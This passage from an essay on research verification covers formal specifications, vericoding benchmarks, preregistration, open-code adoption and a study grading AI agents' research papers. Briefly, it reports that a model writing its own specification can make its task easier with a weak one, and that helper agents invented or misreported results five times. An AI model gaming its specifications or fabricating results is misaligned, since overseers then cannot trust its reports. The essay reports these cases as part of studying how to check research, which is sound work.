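In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny (a language that finds many proof steps automatically), 44% in Verus (a tool for checking Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the gaps don't come only from the languages.

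These figures are a poor guide to what current systems can prove. In 2026, AI systems formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and the Navier–Stokes result, which are far harder than most proofs about short programs. It is less clear how much better they have become at writing specifications. When a proof is wrong, Lean returns an error message that the model can use to correct it, but a specification that is too weak produces no error and makes the proof easier. Meta's textbook project is evidence from 2026 that AI systems can still produce many formal statements that compile but are wrong.

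A model that writes both the specification and the program can make its task easier, even unintentionally, by writing a specification that is easy to satisfy. It is safer for a person to approve the specification before a model writes the program. The reader benefits most when the specification is short and the program is long, because they can check a page of requirements instead of thousands of lines of code.

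Tests can also check too little. Eigner and colleagues cite a study in which researchers made the tests in a standard coding benchmark more thorough, and a substantial share of the programs that had passed then failed. A proof that a program meets its specification covers every input, but the specification can still leave out a requirement.

### Why most empirical claims have no formal specification

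A formal specification describes mathematical objects, such as numbers, lists and functions, whereas an empirical claim is about the world. For example, a paper might claim that a training program raised wages by 4%. A researcher could specify in Lean how to calculate the estimate from a table of wages, and prove that the code does this correctly. But the wages in Lean would just be a list of numbers. The proof wouldn't establish whether the workers reported them accurately, or whether the people who signed up would have earned more anyway.

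The researcher could go further and prove that the estimate would, on average, equal the true effect if chance alone decided who received the training, everyone stayed in the study, and nobody's training affected anyone else's wages. This would usefully make the assumptions explicit, but somebody would still have to look at how the researcher ran the study to find out whether they hold.

Many empirical claims also use words without an exact definition. If a paper concludes that a therapy reduces stress, a formal version has to replace "stress" with something measurable, such as a score on a questionnaire. The formal claim might then be easy to check, but psychologists would still have to judge whether the score measures stress.

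Eigner and colleagues also describe, but haven't evaluated, a version of their procedure for statistics. The system runs the same analysis in Python and R and compares the results number by number. It writes all the code before running any of it, so that it can't adjust a setting in response to a result. If a claim leaves the choice of test open, the system runs more than one version. Even when the results match, it never reports a claim as proved, only as supported, not supported or inconclusive, because the data or the plan could still be wrong.

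## How much of real research each technique can capture

A claim without a formal specification may still be checkable in another way, such as by rerunning the calculation behind it. The table compares the six techniques and gives one failure of each from the cases above.

| Technique | What the reader checks | What the check costs | What it leaves open | Research it fits | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
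| Preregistration | whether the reported analysis was the planned one | comparing plan and paper by hand | whether the plan was any good | tests of a prediction on new data | 24 of 27 studies had undisclosed deviations (Claesen and colleagues) |
| Held-out test set | the score on unseen cases | building and guarding the set, then almost nothing per score | why the method works | predictive methods and AI systems | Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena (Singh and colleagues) |
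| Evaluation harness | a score or time under fixed conditions | about $3 for a NanoGPT record, over $40,000 for a row of ARC-AGI-3 scores | whether other conditions would change the result | AI systems and training methods | news reports compared scores from two different harnesses (TNW) |
| Executable paper | whether the data and code give the printed result | one command, or 13 days for a thorough check (Brodeur and colleagues) | whether the data and analysis are sound | quantitative work with data that authors can share | authors' data were available for 24% of 600 papers (Miske and colleagues) |
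| Provenance log | which run or source a result came from | following links and judging the evidence | whether the conclusion follows | computational work, especially by AI agents | a simple search accepted at least 87% of unsupported numbers (Alfaqeeh and colleagues) |
| Machine-checkable specification | whether a formal statement follows from the axioms | computer time and an expert's reading of the definitions | whether the result matters, and why it is true | mathematics and software | an early Navier–Stokes version allowed an empty region of space (Freeman) |

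In most of these failures the software did its job. People reported selectively, withheld files, compared the wrong scores or wrote the wrong statement.

### Adoption and reach

Adoption is the share of research that uses a technique now, and reach is the share that could use it. A technique with high reach but low adoption needs better incentives or tools, but if its reach is low, no journal policy will help much.

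Registrations and shared code are the easiest to count, and several surveys have counted them. *A new Open Science Indicator* (LaFlamme, 2024) covers articles from the publisher PLOS. Hardwicke's *Prevalence of transparent research practices in psychology* describes a manual check of 400 articles from 2022, half of them from prominent journals. In medicine, *Core open science practices in major medical journals* covers 303 articles, and *Open Science Practices in Systematic Reviews From 2014 to 2024* covers reviews that pool the results of earlier studies. *Transparency in epidemiological analyses of cohort data* covers articles that draw on one long-running Norwegian study of parents and children.

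| Research | Registered | Shared code |
|---|---|---|
| PLOS articles, 2023 (code: early 2024) | 7% | 17% |
| Psychology, all journals | 7% | 8.5% |
| Psychology, prominent journals | 14% | 14% |
| Randomized trials in major medical journals | 99% | at most 5% |
| Meta-analyses in the same journals | 56% | at most 18% |
| Other articles in the same journals | 12% | at most 23% |
| Systematic reviews, 2024 | 70% | 1% |
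| Articles from the Norwegian study | 0.4% | 4.2%, including written instructions |

The 7% for PLOS is a share of all research articles, including those that test no prediction, so it does not measure how often authors preregister studies suited to it. LaFlamme's method also detects only a fixed list of about 30 registries and may miss others.

In the medical journals, registration varied widely by type of study. Nearly all randomized trials were registered, compared with 12% of the articles that were neither trials nor meta-analyses. Trials suit a fixed plan, but researchers also have little choice about registering them. Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, credits a 2004 requirement by medical journal editors with remaking how researchers report trials. A registration can still lack detail, and only 41% of the trials shared a statistical analysis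 plan.

Far more of these trials could have shared their analysis code than did. Researchers analyze practically every trial with statistical software, yet at most 5% of these trials shared any code. Patient privacy rarely justifies withholding a script, though it is a good reason to withhold data.

It is harder to judge how much of the research in the Norwegian articles preregistration could cover, because researchers may have seen existing data before writing the plan. But if the data's holder releases them only on application, a plan dated before the release is still good evidence that the researchers had not seen them.

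A field in which few papers share code may still share it in most of the papers that use it. *The rise of open data practices among bioscientists at the University of Edinburgh* examined 555 papers from 2014 to 2023, of which 20% used and shared code, 14% used code without sharing it, and 66% used none. Only 13% of biotechnology papers shared code, compared with 32% in stem cell research. But only 20 of the 130 biotechnology papers used any code, and 17 of those shared it, compared with 34 of the 62 stem cell papers that used code, although these numbers are small.

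Adoption can rise quickly. The share of systematic reviews with a registered protocol rose from 35% in 2014 to 70% in 2024. In *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, Ertaç, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) counted 7 preregistered papers in 19 leading journals in 2017 and 190 in 2023. The total number of experiments is unlikely to have grown 27-fold in that time, so the share that were preregistered probably rose too.

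Surveys of researchers give higher figures for preregistration than counts of articles do. In UKRN's *Open Research Programme Survey 2025 Report*, which has 1,408 responses from 19 British institutions, 25% of researchers said they used preregistration. *Open science practices in five leading journals in the organizational sciences* cites a poll in which about half of psychologists said they had preregistered hypotheses. These results are compatible with Hardwicke's figure of 7% of articles, because a researcher who has preregistered only one study can count as a user.

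An article can also have an open-data badge even though its results don't fully reproduce. Lovén cites a test of one journal issue in which only one in 14 articles with the badge fully reproduced.

Almost any theorem can in principle be stated formally, but mathematicians still publish most proofs only in prose. In OpenAI's October release, 42% of the main results had a Lean version, but that release came from one company with very large computing resources, so the figure can't be taken as representative of the field.

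### Ten claims from an invented paper

Even a paper that uses every technique will contain claims that none of them can settle. Coverage is the share of its claims that they can. As an illustration, suppose a machine learning paper introduces a method that lets a language model skip some of its layers when the next word is easy to predict. It makes ten claims:

| Claim | Most useful technique | Can it settle the claim? |
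|---|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy on a public benchmark rises from 71% to 74%. | evaluation harness | yes |
| 2. The gain does not come from leaked test questions. | held-out test set | yes |
| 3. Without the skipping rule, accuracy falls back to 72%. | executable paper | yes |
| 4. The model answers 20% faster on a given chip. | evaluation harness | yes |
| 5. Under stated conditions, skipping changes the output by no more than a certain bound. | machine-checkable specification | yes |
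| 6. The results average every run the authors made. | provenance log | in part |
| 7. Accuracy rises because the model spends more effort on difficult words. | preregistration | in part |
| 8. The method works for any language model. | held-out test set | in part |
| 9. Nobody has used this idea before. | none | no |
| 10. The method is important because it will make AI affordable for more people. | none | no |

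A "yes" still depends on doing the check well. For claim 2, an organizer could write new questions and score the old and new methods on them. With 1,000 questions, the bound for fixed submissions gives a margin of about 4.7 points on each score, which is too wide to confirm a three-point gain. With 10,000 questions, the margin is about 1.5 points, which is just narrow enough. The bound is conservative, and comparing the methods question by question would usually take fewer questions.

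For claim 5, Lean can confirm the theorem but not whether a real network meets its conditions. If one condition limits the size of the network's weights, a short script can measure them. The theorem is useful to an engineer only if both checks succeed.

The claims in the middle of the table need more than one technique, and even together the techniques leave gaps. For claim 6, independent software can log every run on one system, but the authors may have done other runs elsewhere. To test the explanation in claim 7, the authors could register a prediction that blocking the extra effort on difficult words removes the gain. If the prediction holds, it rules out some rival explanations but not all of them. Claim 8 covers every language model, including ones that don't exist yet, so tests on 20 models could refute it or make it more plausible, but not prove it.

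Five of the ten claims get a "yes", but I chose the claims for illustration, so that share is not an estimate for real papers. It also depends on how I count claims. If the authors had reported 12 benchmarks instead of one, 16 of 21 claims (76%) would be checkable, but readers would know no more about why the method works or whether it is new. A better study would have several people list the claims in a random sample of papers, weight them by importance and compare their judgments.

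Incomplete adoption lowers the share further. If rerunning code settles two of ten claims and 17% of papers share code, readers can settle about 3% of all claims this way. If every paper shared code, this would rise to 20%, and going higher would require techniques that cover other claims.

Other writers put the limit of automated checking in roughly the same place. Briggs, in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research, Adjudication and Attention Will Become the Bottlenecks*, asks whether a claim is coherent, whether the authors tested and interpreted it properly, and whether new data would give a similar result. He expects software to handle most of the first two questions soon, but answering the third requires collecting new data. He argues that choosing the "best" work depends on values, so different readers will need different rankings. Lovén would largely leave AI tools to check numerical agreement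 and citations and to run code, and have people certify that the framing is sound and the contribution new.

Briggs's view of coherence and interpretation is more optimistic than the one in the table, though he says judgments about measurement and interpretation are currently harder to automate than running code or trying other analyses.

### Two research questions and two rejections

A set of invented claims can't show how much the uncheckable ones matter. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the answers couldn't be looked up, and gave each question to an AI agent. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

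One question was whether researchers can describe and control a language model's personality traits as directions in the space of its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tables of data, such as patient records, becomes less accurate on new cases whose true answers nobody knows yet. The alarm should not go off for harmless changes in the data.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional money for GPUs, web access, and AI reviewers for its drafts. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

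The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 (reject) and the alarm paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject). Both agents began with ideas that the graders found reasonable and similar to the graders' own early approaches, but dropped the ambitious ones after small tests. The first agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The second gave up all six of its approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such approach works. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

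#### Which objections the techniques would have caught

The agents' work was already easy to check in several ways. A single script reproduced all the results, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case. The work would therefore have passed as an executable paper with a sound log, but the graders would still have rejected it.

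The six techniques could address some of the objections. Viet Nguyen, who graded the alarm paper, noticed that the main text and an appendix described two different tests. A reader could find out which one the agent used by tracing the result back to its code. Nguyen also asked why the agent had written its own version of a rival method when the original code was public, and a shared harness would have supplied that code.

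The alarm also did worse on real changes to the data than on artificial ones, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.76 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A held-out set of real cases would have made the lower figure the main result. The agent had reported that figure anyway. Nguyen asked for more real data but said the answer would not change his score.

His most serious objection was to the paper's conclusion. The agent had tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no internal signal would. The back-translation that Eigner and colleagues propose could catch this, because a sentence such as "this code tests these signals" is clearly narrower than a claim about all signals. Narrowing the claim would make the paper accurate but leave it with little to offer.

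David Africa, who graded the personality paper, objected that the agent had picked its five traits by hand, and that the results did not extend when it tried ten. Preregistration would have shown whether the agent chose the traits before seeing results, but not whether the choice made sense. He also suspected that the paper's main measure was circular, because the agent trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. Rerunning the script would give the same count, so it would not expose any circularity. An independent measure that the agent had never seen would be a better test, but someone would first have to realize it was needed.

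The technique cannot capture the remaining objections. Africa could not see what problem the method solved, since by the paper's own account it did no better than an existing method under equal conditions. Nguyen found that the proposed alarm largely repeated earlier work. Both found the writing dense and could not tell what mattered.

Stage 1 review of a Registered Report might have caught most of this before the experiments began. A referee could have questioned the traits, the word count and the artificial data after reading a few pages. This would save computing and some of the referee's time, but the referee would still need to be an expert. The review would help only if the agent followed the approved plan, and both agents abandoned their own plans within hours.

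#### How far to trust the result

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, had their own preferred answers to the questions, and are co-authors of the study. Several of the study's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They also published the reviews so that others can judge them.

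The choice of agent does not seem to explain the failures. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, Codex. This agent registered its hypotheses, reported a negative result honestly and found a real data set. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, much of it on small trials, and again contributed nothing new. They did not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5, because Anthropic restricts its use for advanced AI research.

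### Does rewarding checkable work change what people study?

If journals and funders reward results that are easy to check, researchers may choose questions that produce them. A psychologist might study reaction times instead of grief, because a computer records reaction times exactly. This could happen without anyone cheating. Lovén argues that institutions should reward checking because researchers put effort where it earns recognition and grants. The same incentive would draw researchers towards questions whose answers pass the checks.

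AI adds a second pressure, because it reduces the work needed for some kinds of research more than for others. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed work up to June 2026 in *AI for Auto-Research* and concluded that AI does best on structured tasks that something outside the model can check, and much worse where novelty or scientific judgment matters.

When AI speeds up easily checked research, a group can end up doing more open-ended research or none, depending on what its funder rewards. Suppose a group has 1,000 hours a year and spends 100 on each of ten projects, five easy to check and five open-ended. AI then cuts each easily checked project to 20 hours. If the group still does five of those, it has 900 hours left, enough for nine open-ended projects. But if its funder counts papers, the group does best by spending all 1,000 hours on 50 easily checked projects.

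The evidence for steering here is indirect. In a selective overview of 15 projects on automated AI research, Kirgis and colleagues list 12 that score agents automatically and three that rely on human reviewers. Automatic scores are objective and easy to repeat, but relying on them leaves open-ended research with far fewer tests.

Their own agents showed the same drift on a small scale. When AI reviewers criticized the foundations of a draft, the agents narrowed the claims and added caveats until the paper was honest but dull. Africa observed that each time the agent discarded a hypothesis, the next one was less interesting. The agents may have lacked better ideas, so this does not prove that the reviews caused the drift.

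Steering can also be useful, for example if Registered Reports encourage researchers to test riskier hypotheses. Researchers could measure the effect of such policies by comparing the topics of a journal's papers before and after it starts to require code or a registered plan, using similar journals that made no change as controls.

#### Whether cheap checks free experts' time

Supporters of restructuring reply that quick checks leave experts more time for everything else. Lovén's division of labor depends on this. He argues that automation gives checkers a lasting advantage where there is a true answer to compare with, such as whether code produces a stated number, but that AI helps the writer as much as the reviewer where reviewers judge how persuasive a paper is. On this view, experts should stop spending hours on arithmetic that a program can check.

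The time saved is limited to what referees spend on routine checks. If a referee spends four hours per paper on routine checks and four on judgment, removing all the routine work lets them handle at most twice as many papers. Submissions to large AI conferences have more than quadrupled since 2020, and growth at that rate would use up the saved hours and leave the experts no extra time for any one paper.

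Briggs expects things to get worse before they improve. AI will produce plausible papers faster than anyone can collect new data to test them, and authors will be able to try many theories and analyses until one looks convincing. Rerunning such a paper's analysis would take little effort, but it would only confirm the numbers. He suggests using AI to retest claims automatically whenever a regular survey publishes new data, and saving expensive replications for the claims that matter most, which people would still have to choose.

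### When better models make a task checkable

Some research may look uncheckable only because current models do it badly. A checker can grade attempts only if some are better than others. Suppose an expert lists 14 requirements for reproducing an experiment. If every model's code fails all 14, the list seems useless. Once some models meet five requirements and others nine, the same list can rank them, and developers can use it to train better ones.

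Several techniques can now capture more of real research because AI has improved. Agents are now good enough at rerunning other people's code for this to be a realistic routine check, and AI systems can write Lean versions of long proofs that few people would have paid experts to formalize. Experts can also underestimate what agents will be able to do. Before the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. The agents fixed all except one of the technical problems they met.

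AI reviewers could later become able to judge the quality of research. The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision. But it was too lenient, typically calling a paper a weak reject when the experts rejected it outright. It also listed fatal problems alongside trivial ones, so the agents treated them alike. One of the outside AI tools recommended accepting early drafts.

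Better models will not make every claim checkable. Reasoning cannot replace measurements that nobody has made, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which question matters more. The apparent success of the AI reviewers is also hard to interpret, because both papers were bad. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. A fairer test would mix the agents' papers with the human authors' papers on the same questions, remove the names, and see whether the AI reviewers can tell which ones the experts would accept.
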